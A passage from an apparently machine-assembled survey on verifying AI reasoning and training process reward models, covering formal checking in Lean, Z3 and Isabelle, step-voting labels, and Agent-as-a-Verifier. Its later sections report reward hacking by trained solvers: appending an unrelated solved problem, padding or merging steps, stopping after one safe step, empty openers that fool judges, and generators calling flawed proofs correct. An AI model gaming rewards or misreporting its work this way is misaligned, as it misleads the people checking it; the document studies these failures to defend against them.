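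Missing evidence has to count against an answer. Scoring "not found" the same as "supported" lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with four attempts from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above its accuracy with a single attempt.

Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the verdicts on sub-questions, but one model missed a larger share of the failed requirements. In the sample, Gemini-3-flash marked 81% of the sub-questions for wrong answers "supported", mostly correctly. The published counts imply that its five wrong answers failed 20 requirements, of which it flagged 16. GPT-5-mini flagged 34 of 35. These samples are tiny, but they show why overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a model catches failures here too.

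The written verdicts also helped the team find ten errors in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. One question included the claim that an article's author had won an architecture medal. FineVerify found no evidence that the author and the medallist were the same person, and human reviewers confirmed that they only shared a name.

A "supported" verdict means a model has found a document and judged that it supports the claim. Either the document or the model's judgment can still be wrong.

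### Inspecting what an agent delivered

A software agent's account of its work can differ from the files it leaves behind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, check the files directly. Their system gives language models six separate roles, but an ordinary program computes the verdict from fixed rules:

- An extractor lists the agent's claims and how they depend on each other, before anyone runs a check.
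- A compiler turns the claims into conditions to check. For the final result, it works from the task and basic information about the starting files, without seeing the agent's work. The agent therefore can't lower the standard to, say, "the provided tests pass".
- A critic looks for missing conditions and for conditions that would reject correct work.
- The other three roles propose a check for each condition, run it, and review whether the outcome settles the condition.

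A check that crashes or is unavailable never counts as a pass. The agent's log is not enough to decide whether the delivered files meet a condition. A refutation requires conclusive evidence.

The team tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using five recorded runs of each. In 36 tasks, some runs had passed the official tests and others had failed. The system ranked a passing run first in 30 of these, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to score the transcripts. The transcript verifier's best published setup, which used a different model, ranked a passing run first in about 28. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed, which may favour a system that gives only a few distinct grades.

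The checks can also run while an agent works. The agent then receives counterexamples and can correct its mistakes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, software vulnerabilities | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The verifier made runs take about ten times as long. The team ran each task once per condition. It did not give the unaided agent the same extra computation, so part of the gain may come from that computation rather than from the checks.

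On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical comparison to detect, but the verifier refuted it by analysis. In another case, a program for computing eigenvalues had received full marks, although the benchmark's official correctness tests tried only one random matrix of each size. The verifier used code to try 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task.

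The system still makes mistakes about which facts to trust. In one database task, it accepted a failing run because it compared the result with data that the agent itself had repaired. In a video task, it rejected a working program because the program imported a standard Python module that wasn't among the three packages named in the instructions. With a stronger model in every role, the system avoided some other errors but still made both of these.

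### Training a PRM on formally checked steps

Formal tools can also supply training labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoVer, a method that uses Z3, a solver that looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true, and Isabelle, which checks formal proofs.

Suppose a problem states that P implies Q, that Q implies R, and that P is true. A model writes:

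- Step 1: P implies Q, and P is true. Therefore Q.
- Step 2: Q is true, and P implies Q. Therefore R.

Z3 checks a step by searching for a case in which the premises it cites are true and its conclusion is false. It finds no such case for Step 1, so the step is valid. It finds one for Step 2, with Q true and R false, so that step is invalid. R does follow from the original problem, but Step 2 cites the wrong premise. The formal check rejects this true but unjustified step, whereas rollouts and numerical tests tend to accept such steps.

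Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps this way, and half of the steps were wrong. They used Z3 to label steps in logic problems and Isabelle to label steps in formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote the solutions in the formal notation. The labelling didn't need an answer key for individual steps, human annotators or rollouts.

The team then trained PRMs on the formal steps and tested them on ordinary prose. Training raised the ProcessBench score of a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B from 67.4 to 77.3, and of one based on Qwen 2.5 7B from 75.9 to 85.8. These scores are AUROC, roughly the percentage of the time the PRM rates a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50. The gains were about as large on olympiad-level problems as on grade-school problems, although all the mathematical training examples were at grade-school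 level.

AUROC measures ranking, though, and doesn't show how many errors a PRM would catch at a usable threshold. Using the PRMs to choose among seven solutions raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. On three reasoning tasks unlike the training data, such as tracking shuffled objects, the gain was six points with Llama and one with Qwen.

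Training on formal labels can also make a PRM too strict about informal writing. One solution rounded 245/45, or 5.444..., to 5.44 in a step where the difference didn't matter. The Llama model scored the step 1.00 before that training and 0.68 after. A developer could use FoVer's labels to teach a PRM about logical validity, but would still need examples of acceptable informal writing.

### Writing prose proofs as explicit claims

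Much research mathematics is hard to translate for Z3 or Isabelle because formal libraries lack the definitions it needs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, introduced in the previous section, rewrites a proof as modules that can be checked separately, keeping the natural language but adding the structure of a formal proof. The rewritten proof records which modules depend on which, and the format forbids circular dependencies. Modules can also inherit shared assumptions, such as "in this section, S is a vector space".

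For B2, the module might read:

- Premises: x is positive. The first factor is smallest at x = 1 and the second at x = 2.
- Conclusion: the product is smallest at x = √2.
- Argument: √2 is the geometric mean of 1 and 2.

The verifier must decide whether this argument proves the conclusion from these premises. If the argument cites another module, it must also show that that module's premises hold. The gap in B2 is easier to see here than in a fluent solution that ends with the right answer.

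The method's clearest gain over direct judging was on research proofs. Experiments on Hard2Verify suggest that the rewriting itself helps. Judging the rewritten proof in a single call beat judging the original, although checking each module separately worked better. Checking the original steps one at a time, with or without the rest of the solution, did worse than the full method. The method's advantage also held for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on a sample of 35 research papers.

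A language model still judges every module, so the method provides no guarantees. In the test on research proofs, the team therefore added a separate initial check that the proof addressed the assigned problem. Fully formal proofs also need this check.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code, regardless of who wrote the proof. This is a much stronger guarantee than a model's approval, but it applies only to the formal statement.

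For example, "the minimum is 8" in Solution A claims both that the product is at least 8 for every positive x and that some x makes it equal 8. If a translator writes only the first claim, Lean will accept a proof of it, because it is true, even though the solution's answer is wrong. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other translation errors, including missing assumptions, extra conditions and reversed implications.

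These errors are common when models write the formal statements. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a tool-using agent produced Lean statements that compiled for 87.2% of problems, but only 57.7% counted as faithful to the original. Compiling is a weak test because it shows only that the statement is well formed.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on his Xena Project blog, gives an example that defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, even though it is false and has no valid proof.

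*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises Buzzard's four criteria for checking a Lean repository: the statement should match a trusted version, the code should build cleanly, the proof should establish exactly the target theorem, and an independent kernel should accept it.

Even compiling a formal proof can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran it in a sandbox, because unknown code can delete files, and his computer ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

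The last two questions guard against shortcuts and tampering. A Lean file can use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, or declare the desired result as an extra axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends using Lean's command for listing the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any added assumptions. It also warns about "native_decide", a command that makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Checking the proof with an independent kernel helps because Lean's own kernel has had a soundness bug, which can make a kernel accept a false proof.

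### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's 2026 releases made these questions urgent. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a small set of results, and the company's model formalised every argument in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

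The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October. They note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

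A complete Lean proof of the affected result would have exposed a sign error that broke the argument. But the three withdrawals don't show how much safer the formalised papers are, because the sample is small and the easier results may have been formalised first.

Some of the Lean code also covers less than the paper. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a pipeline that recorded only "has Lean code" would still give the whole paper the wrong label.

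### Reading statements instead of proofs

When a computer can check the proof, the remaining human work is mostly reading the statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that, for the August results, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

This can save a lot of work. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Human experts have checked Mathlib carefully, so a reader can concentrate on the nine lines.

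Other statements take far longer to read. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. There are about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

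By mid-November, nobody had systematically applied Buzzard's tests to the October release, though he saw no reason to expect failures. Checking that many statements is still a large job for the few people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics.

Proving a faithful formal statement also doesn't show that the written argument is right. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that automated search looks for any formal proof, which may not follow the written one. Lean could use the square identity above to prove that the minimum is 9, and B2 would still be unjustified. To label steps, *FaithSieve* therefore checks them individually in Lean and treats the result as strong evidence only if the formal claim matches the written one.

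### Choosing a tool for each step

| What needs checking | Suitable tool | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or algebraic identity | Computer algebra | The solution may not have justified using it |
| A claim about every x | A search for counterexamples, then a proof | The search may miss a counterexample |
| A fact about the world | Retrieved documents | The source or the model's reading of it |
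| Files or software | Tests on the delivered version | The tests may omit a requirement |
| A short deduction | Z3, Isabelle or Lean, using only the stated premises | The translation into formal language |
| An argument that is hard to formalise | Separate modules judged by a model | The rewriting and the model's judgment |
| A complete theorem | Lean | The meaning of the statement, and the written argument |

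The choice also depends on what the label is for. If a user needs only the minimum value, computer algebra is enough to confirm Solution B's answer of 9. If the solution will become training data for step-by-step reasoning, the check of B2 should use only the premises that B states, because a tool that can construct its own proof will confirm the result without finding the gap.

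## Making step labels for training without an answer key

Most labelling methods described so far depend on people, answer keys or formal tools. A developer who has none of these can have a model check each solution many times and, where the checks agree, use their verdict as the label. A verifier trained on those labels can then rely on one check per solution.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline from the first problem to the trained solver. The team, from Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, originally called the method SPARK.

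### A million checks

The pipeline has four stages:

1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions, in numbered steps, to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. This gives 64,000 solutions.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times. It sees no reference answer. In each check it writes an analysis of every step, marks the step "correct" or "incorrect", and ends with a yes or no for the whole solution.
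3. A program combines the 16 checks and keeps one of them as the training example.
4. The team fine-tunes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the roughly 63,000 examples that survive filtering.

The second stage takes about a million checks, but a developer has to run them only once. The prompt's worked example sets the convention that a step is wrong if it uses a wrong number from an earlier step. Hard2Verify uses the same convention.

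The team trained three kinds of verifier on the checks. The first gives only the overall verdict. The second, called the short verifier below, gives a verdict on each step and then the overall verdict, without explanation. The third, called the explaining verifier, explains each verdict before giving it.

### Voting on verdicts and voting on steps

Suppose a model checks Solution B five times. B2 is the unjustified guess, and B4 rests on it. The checks are invented.

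| Check | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect | no |
| 2 | correct | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| 3 | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect | no |
| 4 | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | no |
| Majority | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect | no |

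Voting on the verdict uses only the last column. "No" wins four votes to one, and the program picks one of the four checks with that verdict at random. It may pick check 4, which wrongly rejects the calculation in B3, or check 5, which misses the gap in B2.

Voting on each step takes the majority label in every column and then picks a check whose labels match all of those majorities. Only checks 1 and 3 match, so the training example has the right label for all four steps.

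The second method can approve every step of a solution that every check rejected. Suppose three checks of a three-step solution each reject a different step. Each step then passes by two votes to one. No check matches the majority labels, so there is no written analysis to train on, and a program that stored only those labels would record the solution as fully correct. Such solutions are worth discarding or sending to a person. They were probably rare in this experiment, since filtering removed only about 1,000 of the 64,000 solutions. Using an odd number of checks avoids ties.

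Neither kind of vote corrects a mistake that most of the checks make. If most of them miss a gap in a step, the step enters the training set labeled as correct.

### Having the model criticise its own check

The other method makes one check longer instead of collecting many. Qwen3-32B first checks the solution. In a second call, it reads that check and looks for missed errors, false alarms, bad explanations and a verdict that contradicts the analysis. In a third call, it merges the criticism into the check and rewrites the result as if it had produced everything in one go.

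The failed check of A4 discussed earlier accepted 8 as the minimum because equality holds "for a suitable x". A good criticism would be that the check never specifies this x, and the merged check would then reject the step. If the criticism were instead a mistaken endorsement of the original reasoning, the merging stage would add confident detail to a wrong label.

The hybrid method votes on the verdict first and then has the model criticise and rewrite the winning check.

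### How well the trained verifiers find errors

Rahman and colleagues tested each verifier on ProcessBench, and the scores are average balanced F1. The table also includes verifiers trained on checks for which Qwen3-32B was given the correct final answer.

| How the team made the labels | Calls per solution | Short verifier | Explaining verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
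| One check, criticised and rewritten | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the verdict | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the answer key | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

All four ways of using more computation beat a single check. Self-critique performs well for a method that uses only three calls, but adding it after a vote improved one verifier slightly and made the other worse.

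Step voting beat the answer key by 1.1 points for the short verifier and 2.5 for the explaining one. The team's explanation is that a checker given the answer gives it too much weight. It passes flawed steps in solutions that end correctly, such as Solution B, and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. That may be why the answer key did worse than 16 votes, but the key still added 2.5 and 3.4 points over a single check made without it. The team didn't test the key combined with 16 votes, which might have done best.

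Another training run could also reverse a one-point difference. On the OlympiadBench part, the short verifier scored higher with voting on the verdict (66.6) than with voting on each step (64.5). The gain from voting over a single check is more convincing because it appears in both verifiers.

The team labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the machine's labels. Step voting agreed with the hand labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check, so voting more than halved the disagreements. The trained verifier improved much less than its labels did, perhaps because training on tens of thousands of examples already averages out many random mistakes.

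The labelling model was larger than the model being trained, so the method might just pass on a stronger model's ability. To test this, a second experiment had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct check its own solutions and then learn from those checks. The model scored 65.1 on ProcessBench after training with step voting and 61.8 after training with a single check, compared with 52.2 when it was only prompted to criticise a solution. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the model for the task, with voting adding about three points.

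All these models belong to the Qwen family, and all the problems are in math. GenPRM, whose training labels relied on answer keys, scored 75.2 at half the size. Step voting is a reasonable choice without an answer key, but the results don't justify ignoring an answer key when there is one.

### Scoring error positions with token probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a cheaper method that writes no analysis at all. It puts a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and reads off the probability that a language model gives to that sign. For a solution of T steps, the score of the hypothesis that step j is the first error is

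score(j) = log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1) + log p⁻(j)

Here p⁺(t) and p⁻(t) are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step t. The score for the hypothesis that there is no error is the sum of log p⁺(t) over all T steps.

Suppose the model assigns a plus sign to the four steps of Solution A with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. The probability that A4 is the first error is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.46. The probability of no error is 0.31, and each of the other three steps has a probability below 0.10 of being the first error, so the method would correctly choose A4.

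Judging each solution alone in this way gives poor labels, so the team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne scores about 13 solutions together. The model reads them in sequence, each with its proposed labels, using the earlier ones as examples for judging the later ones. A PRM proposes the error positions, and training rewards it when the original model rates the whole set as plausible.

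The joint score can rise whether or not the labels are right. If every earlier solution is labeled "no error", the model assigns a higher probability to the same label on the next one, which raises the score. Marking the first step of every solution wrong has the same effect. The team therefore subtracts a penalty when more than about three-quarters of a batch falls into these two categories. It also rewards the PRM for spreading its probability over several positions. When this reward was too small, the PRM became nearly certain of its guesses within 400 training steps, and when it was too large, the probabilities stayed close to uniform.

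The result, uPRM, learned from the solutions in PRM800K without their human labels. Its ProcessBench scores average about 48, compared with 37 for the same model judging each solution alone. On the Omni-MATH part, it located the error in 34% of flawed solutions and accepted only 48% of correct ones, so it is not a usable error detector for olympiad problems. The same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reached 65.1 in the experiment where it learned from its own written checks. The training data differed, but the gap suggests that written analysis is worth the extra compute for finding errors.

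### Comparing steps with a reference solution

Some datasets have no step labels but have a full worked solution to each problem. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych) uses that solution as a guide for labeling steps. In a single call, a model matches each step of the solution being labeled with the relevant parts of the problem, the reference solution and the other steps. It then explains whether the step is right and labels it. One step can match several reference steps, because two correct solutions often divide the work differently.

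The reference method needs neither rollouts nor human step labels, but it requires more than an answer key. Labelling a MATH solution took about 4,600 tokens with this method, compared with 10,600 with rollouts. Each method agreed with hand labels on about 76% of steps, but they made different mistakes. Among steps that match a single reference step, the reference method caught 70% of the wrong ones and passed 84% of the correct ones, while rollouts caught 85% and passed 67%. The samples were small (56 MATH solutions), but a developer who can run both methods might keep only the labels on which they agree.

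The PRMs trained on these labels were poor at finding errors in hard problems. These are balanced F1 scores on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, with two methods from above for comparison:

| Source of labels | Size of trained model | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step voting, short verifier | 14 billion | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 7 billion | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Token probabilities (uPRM) | 14 billion | 42.7 | 39.8 |
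| Reference solutions | 3 billion | 19.6 | 23.9 |

The models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Rizvi and colleagues labeled the steps with small models and trained on only about 40,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained the same way did even worse, scoring 5.4 on Omni-MATH. It accepted 82% of the correct solutions there but located only 3% of the errors.

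### Training a solver against the verifier

A verifier that needs no answer key can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. For each problem, the solver writes 16 solutions and each gets a reward r. The training method then computes an advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the verifier accepts four of the 16 solutions, those four get an advantage of +1.73 and the other 12 get −0.58.

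The main experiment used only the verifier's overall verdict, so a solution received a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted it and 0 otherwise. With the explaining verifier, accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when solutions were rewarded for matching the answer key.

Two of the benchmarks are AIME contests with 30 problems each, and the verifier led by only one problem on each contest. But when the team averaged over 16 attempts at every problem, the overall lead was about the same, roughly 45% to 41%.

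One possible reason the fallible verifier beat the correct answer key is that the key rewards lucky solutions such as B, while a verifier can reject some of them. Another is that the verifier learned from Qwen3-32B, which is much larger than the solver, so the reward carried some of that model's knowledge. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they don't measure whether the solver's steps became sounder.

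The short verifier scored higher than the other on ProcessBench, but it raised the solver's accuracy only to 44.1%. A verifier's score for locating errors is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will work as a reward.

### Why majority answers fail as a reward

A developer could skip the verifier and reward whichever final answer is most common among the 16 solutions:

r = 1 if the answer equals the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

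Suppose nine of 16 solutions to the minimum problem make Solution A's mistake and answer 8. Those nine get the reward, and the seven that correctly answer 9 get nothing. Training then makes 8 more common. Once all 16 solutions answer 8, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so this problem no longer provides a training signal.

In a test of this approach, accuracy at first kept pace with the run that used an answer key. It collapsed after about 150 training steps, when the solver had learned to give identical wrong answers. Rewarding the solver's confidence in its own output also led to collapse at around that point.

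A trained verifier is more stable because its standard stays fixed while the solver changes. However, its weaknesses also stay fixed, and reinforcement learning is effective at finding them. When the solver exploits these weaknesses, the reward goes up while the work gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Appending a solved problem

The simplest reward is the verdict y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

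r = y

With this reward, the solver learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated, easy problem with a correct solution. In one case, the assigned problem was to find how many minutes a walk would take. The solver answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The verifier judged the matrix calculation and gave full marks.

With either step-by-step verifier, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. The verifier that gave only an overall verdict worked until about training step 400, then failed suddenly.

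The fix is to multiply the verdict by a format check that an ordinary program carries out:

r = f × y

Here f is 1 only if the response has a single answer section, a single boxed result and no text after the answer. The runs in the previous sections used this rule. It works because the program doesn't have to evaluate the mathematics and the solver can't change the result with a persuasive argument.

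### Splitting the work into trivial steps

Rewarding individual steps creates other opportunities. One formula mixes the share of steps that the verifier marks correct with its overall verdict:

r = f × (0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y)

A rejected solution in which k of n steps pass gets 0.4 × k/n. With four steps, one of them wrong, it gets 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the solver pads it to 40 steps with still only one wrong, it gets 0.39. Correct but empty steps are easy to write, so the solver wrote more of them.

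The solution to one problem about number bases had 19 steps early in training and 39 later. The longer solution uses separate steps for minor observations, such as 97 being "another number in base b". One step wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, and a later step discards 14. One wrong step in a 39-step solution lowers the score by only about 0.01.

This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four reward rules Rahman and colleagues compared. The easiest fix is to drop the step average and use only the verdict.

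Step verdicts work better when a step is rewarded or penalized only if its verdict agrees with the outcome. This rule rewards only the steps marked correct when a solution has a positive advantage, and penalizes only the steps marked wrong when the advantage is negative. On three benchmarks, it reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the answer key. But it too needs a penalty on the number of steps. Without one, solutions kept getting longer, and the verifier marked so few steps wrong in long solutions that the rule had little left to select.

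### Merging everything into one step

A third formula led the solver to do the opposite. It divides each step's reward by the number of steps, K:

step reward = +1/K if the step is correct, −1/K if it is wrong

The training method subtracts μ, the average reward over all steps of all 16 solutions, and adds up the results from each step to the end. For the first step of an entirely correct solution, before scaling, this gives

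K × (1/K − μ) = 1 − Kμ

If μ is 0.15, a correct ten-step solution gets −0.5, while the same solution written as a single step gets +0.85. Although this quantity makes up only a fifth of the full advantage, it led the solver to start putting whole solutions into one step, which defeats the purpose of checking steps.

The bias comes from subtracting a baseline average once per step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports the same collapse with a similar formula and computes the baseline per token instead, so dividing the same text into more steps is no longer penalized. Rahman and colleagues see a penalty on the step count as the missing safeguard, as they do for padding.

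### Stopping after one safe step, or before it

A solver can also do well by not finishing. Some training methods score a solution by its weakest step:

r = minimum of the step scores

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step prevents padding from hiding an error. But adding a step can never raise the minimum, and may lower it. Step A1, the true statement that x + 1/x is at least 2, might score 0.99 alone. A complete and correct solution will usually score lower, because it contains some step to which the verifier gives a lower score.

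*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used an approximation of this minimum to train three Qwen solvers. It compared uPRM with a PRM trained from the same base model on the same solutions, but with human labels. With uPRM as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B learned after about 100 training iterations to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it stated the two cases without solving them and received a reward of 0.99.

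The PRM trained on human labels failed sooner and more crudely. After about 30 iterations, the same solver was writing empty or almost empty responses, which this PRM scored at about 0.65. *Stop Summation* attributes the high scores for such responses to the fact that a PRM scores each step without access to anything that follows it.

To find out why the two PRMs failed differently, the team trained another PRM on uPRM's labels using the ordinary supervised method. With this PRM, the solver stopped giving empty responses and instead put the full solution into one long step. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the training method, though the team doesn't know which feature of the human labels is responsible.

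The two solvers already specialised in mathematics finished training on uPRM's rewards without collapsing. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training with an answer key. So uPRM provided useful rewards for these solvers even though it locates errors poorly.

*Stop Summation* recommends mixing in some reward from an answer key, which an unfinished solution can't earn, but training can still collapse. In the paper's own experiments, training with this mix collapsed at step 365 when the step rewards were doubled. In the Lausanne team's runs, adding answer-key rewards for 10% of the problems didn't reliably prevent collapse, and the smallest solver trained with the human-labelled PRM collapsed earlier with these rewards than without them. Developers who have no answer key can't use this method.

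Judges that see a reference answer have a related weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced one collapsed training run to a judge that rewarded responses consisting only of an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to the judge training data. Judges trained on this data almost never accepted such openers.

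That remedy must be changed for a step verifier. The first sentence of a solution is often a correct step, and labelling it wrong would teach the verifier to reject correct work. The sentence should keep its "correct" label as a step but get a "no" as a whole solution, and the reward should depend on the whole-solution label.

Developers can test for all of these weaknesses before training by taking a few dozen problems and giving the verifier an empty response, a lone opening step, a padded solution, a solution merged into one paragraph, and a wrong answer followed by a solved exercise. If any of these scores higher than a genuine attempt, the solver will probably learn to exploit this. During training, the average response length and step count are worth plotting next to the reward, since a sudden change in either was the visible sign of collapse in most of these runs.

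## Labelling whole proofs automatically

Rollouts can't label a proof that has no final answer, and step voting misses any gap that most of the checks overlook. Counting every objection would catch more of these gaps, but it would also count faults that aren't in the proof. An automatic labeller for proofs therefore has to separate valid objections from false ones.

### Critics that invent faults

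OpenAI ran into this problem when it trained a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they rated highly.

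CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported far more trivial or nonexistent bugs. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of reported bugs is more likely to include any given real one. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critiques and edited them, the results contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques alone, but a fully automatic pipeline has no reviewer to do this editing.

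### Training a verifier on expert scores

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model that both writes and checks proofs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the model in November 2025. The company's procedure for labelling proofs includes a check for invented faults.

The team collected 17,503 problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. That model tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team prompted it to revise each proof several times. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample on a three-level scale:

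- 1: the proof is complete and rigorous.
- 0.5: the overall logic is sound, but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details.
- 0: the proof has a fatal error or a severe omission.

A proof that cites a published result must still prove it. On this scale, Solution A from the opening example gets 0. Solution B probably gets 0.5, because one line of algebra would fill its gap, although a strict examiner might consider the gap severe and give the solution 0.

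The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and predicts a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A separate format reward is 1 if the response contains both an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The team multiplied the two rewards.

This reward depends on the predicted score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose the verifier outputs a score of 0 for Solution A, along with a false claim that step A1 misuses the AM-GM inequality. The expert also gave 0, so the verifier still receives the full reward of 1. Training then makes such false claims more common. The problem mainly affects flawed proofs, because inventing a fault in a correct proof would usually lower the predicted score and therefore the reward.

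### Adding meta-verification

Shao and colleagues' remedy was meta-verification, a second check of whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. An analysis gets 1 if all the faults it reports are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 if none are. Even if all the faults are real, it gets 0.5 if it describes something inaccurately or assigns a score that doesn't fit the faults it lists.

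The verifier then continued training with a combined reward:

reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification score

Here is how this would work for Solution A, assuming the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's analysis of Solution A | Predicted score | Score reward | Meta-verification score | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 is wrong, since no x gives 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
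| A1 misuses AM-GM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 is wrong, and A1 misuses AM-GM | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the analysis misses the fatal error and still gets a perfect meta-verification score, because the meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the faults that an analysis reports. An analysis that reports none counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. The expert's score still penalises the miss during this training, but there is no such safeguard when no expert has scored the proof.

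With the combined reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier gave these quality ratings, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. The team doesn't report expert ratings of the same analyses, which would have settled the question.

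### Teaching the proof writer to admit faults

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a proof generator. The team noticed that when the generator wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward for the self-assessment × its meta-verification score)

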